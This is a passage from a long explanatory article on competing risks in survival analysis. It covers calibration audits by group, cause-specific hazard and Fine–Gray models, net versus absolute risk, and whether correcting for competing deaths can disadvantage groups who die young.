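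Van Geloven and colleagues demonstrate the method on a model that predicts breast cancer recurrence within five years. Among 1,000 Dutch patients aged 70 and over, 103 had a recurrence and 187 died without one. The O/E ratio was 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.99), so the predictions were too high. This model already accounts for deaths, which shows that corrected models need an audit too.

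That interval is wide even with 1,000 patients. For a group making up a tenth of them, it would be about three times as wide, from roughly 0.2 to 1.4. Smaller errors take more people to detect. In the heart attack example, an auditor would need about 340 people in the higher-mortality group and about 7,600 in the lower-mortality group.

Step 6 needs fewer people because the naive and Aalen–Johansen estimates come from the same data, so random error shifts both in the same direction. In da Silva and Alvares's audit of 6,457 loans, the difference between the two estimates had a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points, whereas the margin for either estimate alone would have been about one point. Data from a small group may therefore be good evidence that censoring inflates the group's estimated risk, even when there is too little data to judge reliably whether the model's predictions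 are right overall.

### An audit by ethnicity

*Using the kidney failure risk equation to predict end-stage kidney disease* (Maher, Teece and colleagues, 2023) compared the equation's performance in 27,017 white and 2,728 South Asian patients in England. The C-index was high in both groups, at 0.91 and 0.95. The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio was 0.98 for South Asian patients but 0.62 for white patients, whose risk the equation greatly overestimated.

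The observed risks in these ratios appear to be Kaplan–Meier estimates, which don't account for competing deaths. White patients were on average six years older than South Asian patients and died at a rate of 60 per 1,000 a year, compared with 31. If the rates of death and kidney failure were constant, the absolute five-year risk would be below the Kaplan–Meier estimate by about 13% for white patients and 7% for South Asian patients. The corrected O/E ratios would then be about 0.54 and 0.91.

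Most of the error for white patients must therefore have another cause, since it appears even when the observed risk is also naive. Censoring has a larger relative effect for white patients but a larger absolute effect for South Asian patients (0.3 percentage points against 0.2), because kidney failure was more common among South Asian patients.

### New calibration measures

Alberge and colleagues propose two calibration measures that cover every type of event. The first adds up the gaps between the average prediction and the Aalen–Johansen estimate over the whole follow-up. The second divides the predicted risk for each person who had a given event, at the time it happened, by their predicted risk of ever having it. If the model is right, these ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

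An auditor should apply both measures within each group, because they can miss errors in groups when applied only to the whole population. In the tests on American cancer records, the Aalen–Johansen estimate passed every time, although it gives every patient the same risk.

A pass or fail result also doesn't show how large an error is. SurvivalBoost, a model based on decision trees, failed the test of average risk in all five runs, although its error score was only 0.01. It passed the other test in all five. With enough data, a test can detect errors too small to affect any decision, so the size of the error matters more than whether the model passed.

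### What cross-group rankings can reveal

The group-conditional concordance index (xCI) measures how well a model ranks people from different groups against each other. Wang and colleagues show that the ordinary C-index is a weighted average of the xCI values for every pairing of groups, so it can hide large differences between them. When they used a Cox model to predict strokes in Black and White Americans, it ranked pairs correctly 72% of the time when both people were Black and 75% when both were White. When one was Black and the other White, it was right 83% of the time if the Black person had the stroke first, but only 62% if the White person did.

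A gap like this does not prove that a model is wrong. The table uses the same two groups of 1,000 as before, whose heart attack hazards are spread evenly from 0 to 0.04 a year. Its xCI is a simplified version based only on whether each person has a heart attack within ten years, and it counts people who die of something else as not having one.

| Which person in the pair has a heart attack | Ranked correctly by naive estimate | Ranked correctly by absolute risk |
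|---|---|---|
| The one from the lower-mortality group | 68% | 79% |
| The one from the higher-mortality group | 69% | 57% |

The naive ranking looks fair because it is about equally accurate in both cases. Ranking by the true absolute risk produces a 21-point gap in accuracy between them, because people in the lower-mortality group are more likely to have a heart attack. But it ranks slightly more of all cross-group pairs correctly, 69.2% against 68.5%, so an auditor who tried to close the gap would make the model worse.

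The xCI is more useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same people, because it shows which group moves up the list when places are scarce. It cannot show whether a predicted risk of 18% should be 14%; that requires checking the model's calibration.

### Combining two models

The most direct remedy is to model the competing event as well. An analyst fits one model for the hazard of the event of interest, censoring people at their competing event, and another for the hazard of the competing event, censoring people at their event of interest. Both uses of censoring are correct because each model estimates only a hazard. The analyst then combines them into an absolute risk for a person with characteristics x:

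F₁(t | x) = ∫₀ᵗ λ₁(u | x) exp(−Λ₁(u | x) − Λ₂(u | x)) du.

PREVENT, the American heart risk calculator, works this way. An organization that already has a well-fitted naive model can keep its estimated hazard of the event of interest and add a model of the competing event.

The second model needs its own predictors. In the breast cancer model of van Geloven and colleagues, an 80-year-old's hazard of recurrence is 1.18 times a 69-year-old's, and the confidence interval (0.90 to 1.55) includes 1, which would mean no difference. But her hazard of dying of something else is 3.41 times the 69-year-old's.

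The table shows roughly how leaving age out of the second model affects predictions for two women who differ only in age. It assumes constant hazards, based on the model's average five-year risks of 14% for recurrence and 18% for other deaths, and places one woman as far below the average as the other is above it.

| Age | Naive estimate | Combined, age in both models | Combined, age missing from the model of other deaths |
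|---|---|---|---|
| 69 | 14.4% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| 80 | 16.7% | 13.9% | 15.1% |

When both models include age, the two women have almost the same risk, because the older woman's higher chance of dying first offsets her higher hazard of recurrence. *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* notes that a characteristic can raise the hazard of an event without raising its absolute risk. Leaving age out of the model of other deaths makes the prediction too high for the older woman and too low for the younger one.

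### The Fine–Gray model

The Fine–Gray model avoids the need for a separate model of the competing event by keeping people who have had that event in the denominator. Its subdistribution hazard is the rate of the event of interest among everyone who has not had that event, including those who no longer can:

h₁(t) = F₁′(t) / (1 − F₁(t)),

where F₁′(t) is the speed at which the absolute risk is rising.

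In the ten-patient clinic, the denominator in year 2 is all ten patients, because none has had a heart attack yet. Two have a heart attack that year. In year 4, the denominator is the eight patients who have not had a heart attack, including five who have died, and one of the eight has a heart attack. The estimated share without a heart attack is 8/10 × 7/8 = 70%, so the estimated risk is 30%, which is correct.

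Characteristics enter the model through

F₁(t | x) = 1 − (1 − F₁₀(t))^exp(βx),

where F₁₀(t) is the risk of a reference person and exp(βx) is the constant ratio of a person's subdistribution hazard to the reference person's. The covariates must include things that predict the competing event, since that event affects the risk the model estimates.

When an analyst fits a separate Fine–Gray model for each type of event, a person's predicted risks can add up to more than 100%. *FG TotalFailureProbability*, a technical note, studies this by adding two risks of the form above. Suppose a reference person has a 30% risk of a heart attack and a 40% risk of dying of something else. For someone with a ratio of 3 for both events, the risks would be 1 − 0.7³ = 66% and 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. These total 144%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

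Austin, Steyerberg and Putter (2021), in *Fine-Gray subdistribution hazard models to simultaneously estimate the absolute risk*, prove that this is a fundamental problem with the model. They advise care when risks vary widely between people or when events are common, particularly if the user needs the risk of every type of event. A tool that reports only one risk never shows a total above 100%, but its predictions for the people at highest risk deserve a separate check.

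The correction sometimes makes little difference to decisions. Maher and colleagues compared a Fine–Gray model with their best Cox model, using a predicted five-year risk of 5% as the threshold for referral to a specialist. The Fine–Gray model identified one more patient whose kidneys failed and resulted in three more unnecessary referrals.

### Neural networks for several events

A neural network can also learn the risks of all the events at once. NeuralFG, the network by Jeanselme and colleagues described earlier, is designed so that these risks can't add up to more than 100%.

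Some newer designs make it easier to see where a prediction comes from. *Deep Kernel Aalen-Johansen Estimator* (Shen and Chen, 2025) describes a network that is trained to measure how similar people are, so that they can be sorted into clusters. The prediction for a new person combines the records of the most similar clusters, and someone who matches only one cluster gets that cluster's Aalen–Johansen estimate. An auditor could check whether older people's predictions rest on the records of other older people. *Interpretable Fine-Gray Deep Survival Model for Competing Risks* (Ramachandram, Loefler and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that shows the effect of each characteristic separately, and uses it to predict foot complications in diabetic patients from 29 Ontario hospitals.

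Such networks can still be badly calibrated. DeepHit and another network, SurvTRACE, failed both of Alberge and colleagues' tests in all five runs on the American cancer records. Most models were also worst calibrated for the rarest type of event across the study's datasets.

### Rescaling an existing score

An organization that cannot rebuild its model may be able to multiply its predictions by a correction factor. The theorem of Jeanselme and colleagues gives the right factor for turning a naive estimate into an absolute risk:

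F₁(t) = N(t) × [1 − P(T₂ < T₁ | T₁ ≤ t)].

The probability in brackets covers only people who would otherwise have had the event of interest by time t. Readers may mistakenly use everyone's chance of having the competing event by time t instead, because Jeanselme and colleagues describe the error as proportional to that chance when they explain the theorem in words. The table compares the two factors over ten years.

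| Group | Naive estimate | Correct factor | Result | Mistaken factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower mortality | 18.1% | 0.95 | 17.3% | 0.91 | 16.6% |
| Higher mortality | 18.1% | 0.79 | 14.4% | 0.64 | 11.6% |

In the higher-mortality group, 36% of people die of something else within ten years, but only 21% of those who would have had a heart attack in that time die before it. If someone would have had a heart attack in year 3, only an earlier death prevents it. The mistaken factor, based on the 36%, also removes people for deaths that would have come after the heart attack. It therefore turns an overestimate of risk into an underestimate, and the error is again larger in the higher-mortality group (2.8 percentage points, against 0.7 in the lower-mortality group).

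An analyst can estimate the correction factor for a group by dividing its Aalen–Johansen estimate by its naive estimate. The factor depends mainly on the rate of competing events. In the higher-mortality group, it is 0.79 for people with a heart attack hazard of 0.01 a year and 0.80 for those with a hazard of 0.04. One factor can therefore work for a whole group if its members have similar rates of competing events. A single factor for everyone over 70 would correct too little for the frailest people and too much for the healthiest.

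Rescaling does not fix errors that have other causes. For the Swedish kidney patients aged 70 and over, the factor is 19/28, or 0.68, which lowers the average prediction from 34% to 23%, still above the actual risk of 19%. Multiplying by the O/E ratio of 0.57 would correct the average completely, but this ratio also reflects other faults in the equation that may differ from one hospital to another.

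Alberge and colleagues suggest a different adjustment, which shifts everyone's prediction at each point in time by the gap between the average prediction and the Aalen–Johansen estimate. Because the shift is the same for everyone, it does not change the order of the predictions or the C-index, and it cannot correct a difference between groups unless the analyst applies the method to each group separately. In the heart attack example, the method would lower both groups' predictions to 15.8%. It can also push small predicted risks below zero.

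### Small groups and changing rates

Every remedy needs enough data on how often each group has the competing event. Maher and colleagues had only 104 cases of kidney failure among South Asian patients. They excluded 679 people from other ethnic groups because there were too few to analyse, and another 5,115 because their ethnicity was missing. When the competing event is death, national death rates by age, sex and ethnicity could help fill such gaps, but they would need adjusting because people with kidney disease die sooner than others of the same age.

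A corrected model can become wrong when the rate of competing events changes. Suppose a model correctly predicts a 14.4% ten-year risk of heart attack for the higher-mortality group, and better cancer treatment then lowers the group's rate of other deaths from 0.05 to 0.03 a year. More people now live long enough to have a heart attack, so the true risk rises to 15.7% and the model underestimates it, even though the heart attack hazard has not changed. Using a model in a new place can also make it inaccurate. Ramspek and colleagues warn that a model from a setting with few competing events may be accurate there but overestimate risk where they are common.

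Separate models for heart attacks and other deaths are easier to correct than a Fine–Gray model. If only the rate of other deaths has changed, the analyst can update the model for those deaths and leave the heart attack model alone. A Fine–Gray model combines the two rates, so the analyst has to refit or recalibrate it even when only one has changed.

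## When is it right to censor competing events, and can correcting for them hurt a disadvantaged group?

Censoring competing events can be right for studying what causes heart attacks and, under strong assumptions, for estimating what would happen if nobody died of anything else, but it gives the wrong answer for a patient's actual chance of a heart attack. Using an accurate model that accounts for competing events may lead to less preventive care for a group whose members often die young of other causes, because their absolute risk of a heart attack is lower than expected from their heart attack hazard alone.

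### Censoring in the study of causes

In the two-group example, heart attacks occur at 0.02 a year in both groups, and only the rate of other deaths differs. A researcher who asks whether something about the higher-mortality group causes heart attacks should find no effect. A Cox model that censors other deaths compares the cause-specific hazards and gives a ratio of 1. A Fine–Gray model compares absolute risks, and over ten years its ratio would be about 0.82. This ratio is below 1 because more people in the higher-mortality group die before they can have a heart attack, not because being in the group protects against heart attacks.

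Paul Allison makes this case for censoring in a post for Statistical Horizons, a statistics training company. Allison simulated 10,000 people who could each have event A or event B. Factor X raised the hazard of A only, and factor Z raised the hazard of B only. X and Z were correlated, as risk factors often are, with a coefficient of 0.5. The table gives the estimated effects of each factor as coefficients, where zero means no effect.

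| Effect | True value | Cox model, competing event censored | Fine–Gray model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X on A | 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.420 |
| Z on A | 0 | −0.009 | −0.214 |
| X on B | 0 | 0.021 | −0.187 |
| Z on B | 0.50 | 0.488 | 0.433 |

The Cox model comes close to the truth every time. In the Fine–Gray model, Z appears to reduce event A by about 19% per standard deviation, but only because it causes event B. In a starker example, from a reader's comment under Allison's post, a treatment triples the hazards of both events, yet the Fine–Gray ratio is only about 1.2. This is because the same third of people eventually have the first event with or without the treatment, which only makes it happen sooner.

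The Fine–Gray model is still correct about absolute risk. People with a high Z do have event A less often, and a forecaster needs to know that. Allison accepts that cumulative incidence is the right quantity for predicting how many cancer patients will die of their cancer within five years. The error is interpreting a hazard as an absolute risk, or an absolute risk as a hazard.

Censoring does not guarantee a causal answer either. When Allison added a hidden factor that affected both events, the Cox estimate for X on A fell to 0.347, and Z appeared to reduce A slightly (−0.067). The Fine–Gray estimate for Z was worse (−0.185). Part of the fall in the Cox estimate for X would have happened even without competing events, because omitting a strong predictor from a Cox model pulls the other coefficients towards zero.

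The false effect of Z arises because a hazard is calculated only among people who have had no event yet. People with a high Z who have not yet had event B tend to have a low value of the hidden factor, so they also have fewer A events. Young and colleagues note that this can also happen in a randomized trial, because a treatment that changes who survives makes the surviving groups less alike. They therefore advise against routinely using any hazard ratio to measure a causal effect, contrary to earlier advice from Austin, Lee and Fine and others.

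### Net risk as a deliberate target

Young and colleagues compare risks instead, and their framework makes net risk a legitimate target. Whether a competing event counts as censoring then depends on which risk is being estimated. If a man with prostate cancer dies of heart disease, we know that he will not die of prostate cancer, so his outcome is known for absolute risk. Net risk depends on whether he would have died of prostate cancer in a world without other causes of death, which we do not know. His death therefore censors that outcome, just as moving abroad would.

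They applied both approaches to a trial in which 125 men with prostate cancer received high-dose oestrogen and 127 received a placebo. The table shows one set of their five-year estimates. A ratio below 1 favours oestrogen.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Death from prostate cancer (absolute risk) | 0.76 | 0.47 to 1.24 |
| Death from other causes (absolute risk) | 1.28 | 0.97 to 1.61 |
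| Death from prostate cancer (net risk) | 0.91 | 0.57 to 1.47 |

Oestrogen seems to prevent deaths from prostate cancer, but much of the apparent benefit disappears when the analysis removes deaths from other causes. Another method gave a net risk ratio of 0.98. The intervals are too wide to be conclusive, but the raw counts are a reason for caution about the drug, because 89 men died in each arm. In an extreme case, a drug that immediately killed every patient through heart failure would reduce the absolute risk of prostate cancer death to zero.

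Estimating net risk requires three assumptions, including the independence described earlier. Another is that every kind of patient has some chance of avoiding the competing event. Young and colleagues give the example of infections caught in hospital, where discharge is the competing event. Almost all patients who recover go home, so there is little data for estimating their risk if they stayed.

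The remaining assumption is that "eliminating the competing event" has a definite meaning. But the answer can depend on how the deaths are prevented, as in Greenland's lung cancer example.

Decision-makers have the best reason to want something like net risk when they control the competing event. In the workforce example, employees resign at a rate of 0.15 a year and leave for other reasons at 0.20. Suppose half of those other exits are layoffs that the employer is considering cancelling. The three-year risk of resignation is 27.9% with the layoffs and 31.7% without them. The naive estimate of 36.2% is too high even for this question, because some employees would still leave through retirement, illness or death. The employer should remove only the exits it can prevent, and should ask whether the people it planned to lay off would have resigned at the same rate as everybody else.

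In *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis*, Plečko (2026) chooses to estimate net risk for patients leaving intensive care in Australia, comparing how soon Indigenous and other patients would return if death did not intervene. Frail patients are likely to be prone to both readmission and death, so Plečko repeats the analysis with weak, moderate and strong links between the two instead of assuming they are independent. This is a sensible way to handle an assumption that nobody can test. Net risk suits a comparison of how well the groups recover, but a hospital planning its beds would still need the absolute risk, because patients who die before readmission will not need a bed.

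### When early death lowers a group's risk

Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that models must account for competing events to be both accurate and fair, but the claim about fairness is open to a serious objection. Suppose the higher-mortality group dies young because its members are poor and receive worse care. Correcting the naive model lowers their predicted risk to 14.4%, below a 15% treatment threshold that the better-off group still meets. The poorer group also loses 83 of its 200 places in the prevention programme described earlier. People whom society has failed to protect from other causes of death then receive less protection from heart disease.

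This objection applies even when every prediction is right, so better data would not answer it. Harris and colleagues have a different concern, because they think PREVENT's predictions are wrong for Black and disadvantaged patients.

A similar argument appears in the debate over lung cancer screening. The American model LYFS-CT estimates how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain from three annual scans, and one guideline recommends screening people whose estimated gain is at least 16.2 days. The estimate rises with a person's risk of dying of lung cancer and falls with their risk of dying of anything else. African Americans have a lung cancer death hazard 1.48 times that of similar White people, which raises their estimated gain, and an overall death hazard 1.22 times as high, which lowers it.

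Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, argue that it may be unfair to penalize people for a short life expectancy that results from poor access to care or past discrimination. They recalculate each minority-group member's life expectancy as if that person were White, then use whichever estimate of benefit is higher. This made 13% more African Americans eligible, about 138,000 people, and nobody lost eligibility. By the original model, the newly eligible would gain 15.5 days on average, slightly less than the threshold. Removing race from the model would have cut the number of eligible African Americans by 39%, mainly because the model would then underestimate their risk of lung cancer death.

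Disadvantaged groups often have a higher absolute risk than other people, but the objection can still apply, because they could get less prevention than they would if their members lived longer. *Socioeconomic Deprivation*, a comparison of three heart risk scores, found that the two scores without a measure of deprivation underestimated risk in the most deprived people. The third, ASSIGN, includes deprivation and performed well in both the most and least deprived areas.

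### Can prevention help people who die of something else?

One reply is that a drug cannot prevent a heart attack in someone who dies of cancer before having one. If the drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks, treating 1,000 people in the higher-mortality group prevents about 36 over ten years, not the 45 that the naive estimate implies. For a treatment with a one-off burden, such as an operation, this is a good reason to use absolute risk, because the burden is the same for everyone but the expected benefit is smaller in this group.

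The reply is weaker for a daily pill. People who die stop taking it, so early death reduces the cost of the treatment as well as its benefit. If treatment continues until a heart attack or death, 1,000 people would take the pill for a total of about 8,600 years in the lower-mortality group and 7,200 in the higher-mortality group. In both groups, it would prevent about five heart attacks per 1,000 years of treatment. If that is good value, it is good value for both groups, and there is no good reason to separate them with a threshold based on ten-year absolute risk.

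For such a drug, the cause-specific hazard is a better basis for the decision. A guideline could recommend treatment for people whose heart attack hazard is above 1.6% a year, which corresponds to a ten-year naive estimate of 15%. Both groups would qualify, and doctors could still tell patients their absolute risk.

This argument assumes that the drug works at once and that avoiding a heart attack is equally valuable in both groups. If the benefit takes years to appear, some people will bear the drug's burdens and die before it helps them. People with a short life expectancy also gain fewer years from each heart attack they avoid. Both points matter especially in lung cancer screening, where people have the scans first and gain most of the extra life later.

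### Inflated risks as compensation

Another reply is that a naive model compensates a disadvantaged group poorly. It raises people's scores according to how likely they are to die of something else, whether because of disadvantage or age, so a wealthy 80-year-old gets a larger increase than a poor 50-year-old. When a high score leads to a refused loan or job, the increase harms the people it was supposed to help. The model also misinforms patients about their own risk.

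These are strong reasons not to keep the error on purpose, but removing it can still hurt the poorer group. If a health service corrects its model now and leaves compensation for later, that group loses its 83 places and may get nothing in return. The reply works only if the service decides on any compensation when it corrects the model.

### Setting priorities openly

A health service could instead use accurate predictions and openly give some groups priority. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* (Young, Katki and colleagues, 2025) shows what this would involve in lung cancer screening. It applies LYFS-CT to a national survey of Americans aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked. The table compares a single threshold for everyone with separate thresholds that would make the same share of each group eligible.

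| Group | Share eligible at 16.2 days | Threshold that makes 36% eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 7% | 5.2 days |
| Asian | 9% | 5.6 days |
| White | 20% | 9.5 days |
| African American | 27% | 12.4 days |

A screening rule cannot both treat everyone with the same expected benefit alike and screen equal shares of groups whose benefits differ. A rule that screens equal shares includes a Hispanic person who would gain six days but excludes an African American who would gain twelve. Screening equal shares can also cause more harm from unnecessary scans and follow-up tests in groups that benefit less. Young, Katki and colleagues recommend that guideline committees state which kind of equality they prioritize.

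Stating a priority makes its drawbacks visible, but it does not ensure that the rule helps people who die early. Equal shares would favour Hispanic and Asian people, who have lower death rates than similar White people. The adjustment by Landy and colleagues is better targeted, because it changes only the life expectancy that they consider unfair to count. Making the same substitution for lung cancer risk as well added no African Americans, but it added about 271,000 Hispanic and Asian people, who would gain just under 14 days of life on average.

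In the heart attack example, the equivalent adjustment would calculate the poorer group's risk with the other group's death rate. The result is 17.3%, enough to qualify for treatment at a 15% threshold, though doctors would still tell these patients that their actual risk is 14.4%. Landy and colleagues could promise that nobody would lose eligibility because they set no limit on the number of scans. If places are scarce, giving one to a patient because of this adjustment means denying it to someone else, and a committee would have to defend that choice too.

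### Separating heart disease from other deaths

Any of these policies requires knowing why a group's absolute risk is low. Suppose the heart attack hazard is 0.022 a year in a disadvantaged group and 0.02 in an advantaged group, while the hazard of death from other causes is 0.05 a year in the disadvantaged group and 0.01 in the advantaged group. In the last row of the table, the disadvantaged group has the advantaged group's hazard of death from other causes.

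| Group | Heart attack within ten years | Death from another cause first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.1% |
| Disadvantaged | 15.7% | 35.6% | 48.7% |
| Disadvantaged, with the advantaged group's death rate | 18.8% | 8.6% | 72.6% |

The other columns show that many members of the disadvantaged group die before they can have a heart attack, which makes the group's hearts look healthier in the first column. The group's higher heart attack hazard adds 1.5 percentage points to its risk, and its extra deaths subtract 3.1, leaving its risk 1.6 points lower. If the death rate is changed first, the extra deaths subtract 2.9 points and the higher heart attack hazard adds 1.3, because the effect of each hazard depends on the level of the other.

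Plečko offers a way to trace such gaps to their causes by dividing the difference between groups into three parts. The indirect part comes through things that group membership may influence, such as how ill patients are when they reach hospital. The spurious part comes from characteristics that differ between the groups but are not caused by membership, such as age. The direct part is the remainder. When there are competing events, an analyst can divide group differences in this way for the absolute risk of each event and for the chance of having none.

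Among the 249,958 patients in the Australian data, 10,436 of them Indigenous, survival did not clearly differ between Indigenous and non-Indigenous patients from about 80 days after admission. But Indigenous patients arrived with more acute and chronic illness, which lowered their survival by almost 3 percentage points after 50 days and by more later on. Their younger age offset this, as did the direct part of the difference, which Plečko does not explain. Remoteness and other unmeasured factors could have distorted all three parts.

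This analysis counted every death, so no event competed with the outcome. Plečko also acknowledges that the framework does not separate the effect of a group's hazard for the event of interest from the effect of its competing hazard, as the table above does. The framework could show that poverty lowers a group's absolute risk of heart disease through illness, but not how much of that reduction comes from extra deaths.

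For medical treatments, Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, propose a split of this kind that does not require imagining a world without death. They suppose that a treatment has two components, one acting on the event of interest and the other on the competing event, and ask what each would do alone. The two effects add up to the whole effect of the treatment. *Estimation of separable direct and indirect effects in continuous time* (2020) applies the idea to a disagreement between two scientists. Both can work out how a treatment changed the absolute risks of kidney events and death, but not whether it acted on the kidneys or only on mortality.

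A researcher cannot split poverty into two components and assign them separately. *Generalized interpretation and identification of separable effects in competing event settings* (2020) adds that separable effects can be read simply as direct and indirect effects only if neither component changes a shared cause of both events. Similarly, the last row of the table predicts what a policy would achieve only if the policy reduces other deaths without changing the hazard of heart attack. Preventing road deaths might come close to that, but helping people to stop smoking would change both hazards.
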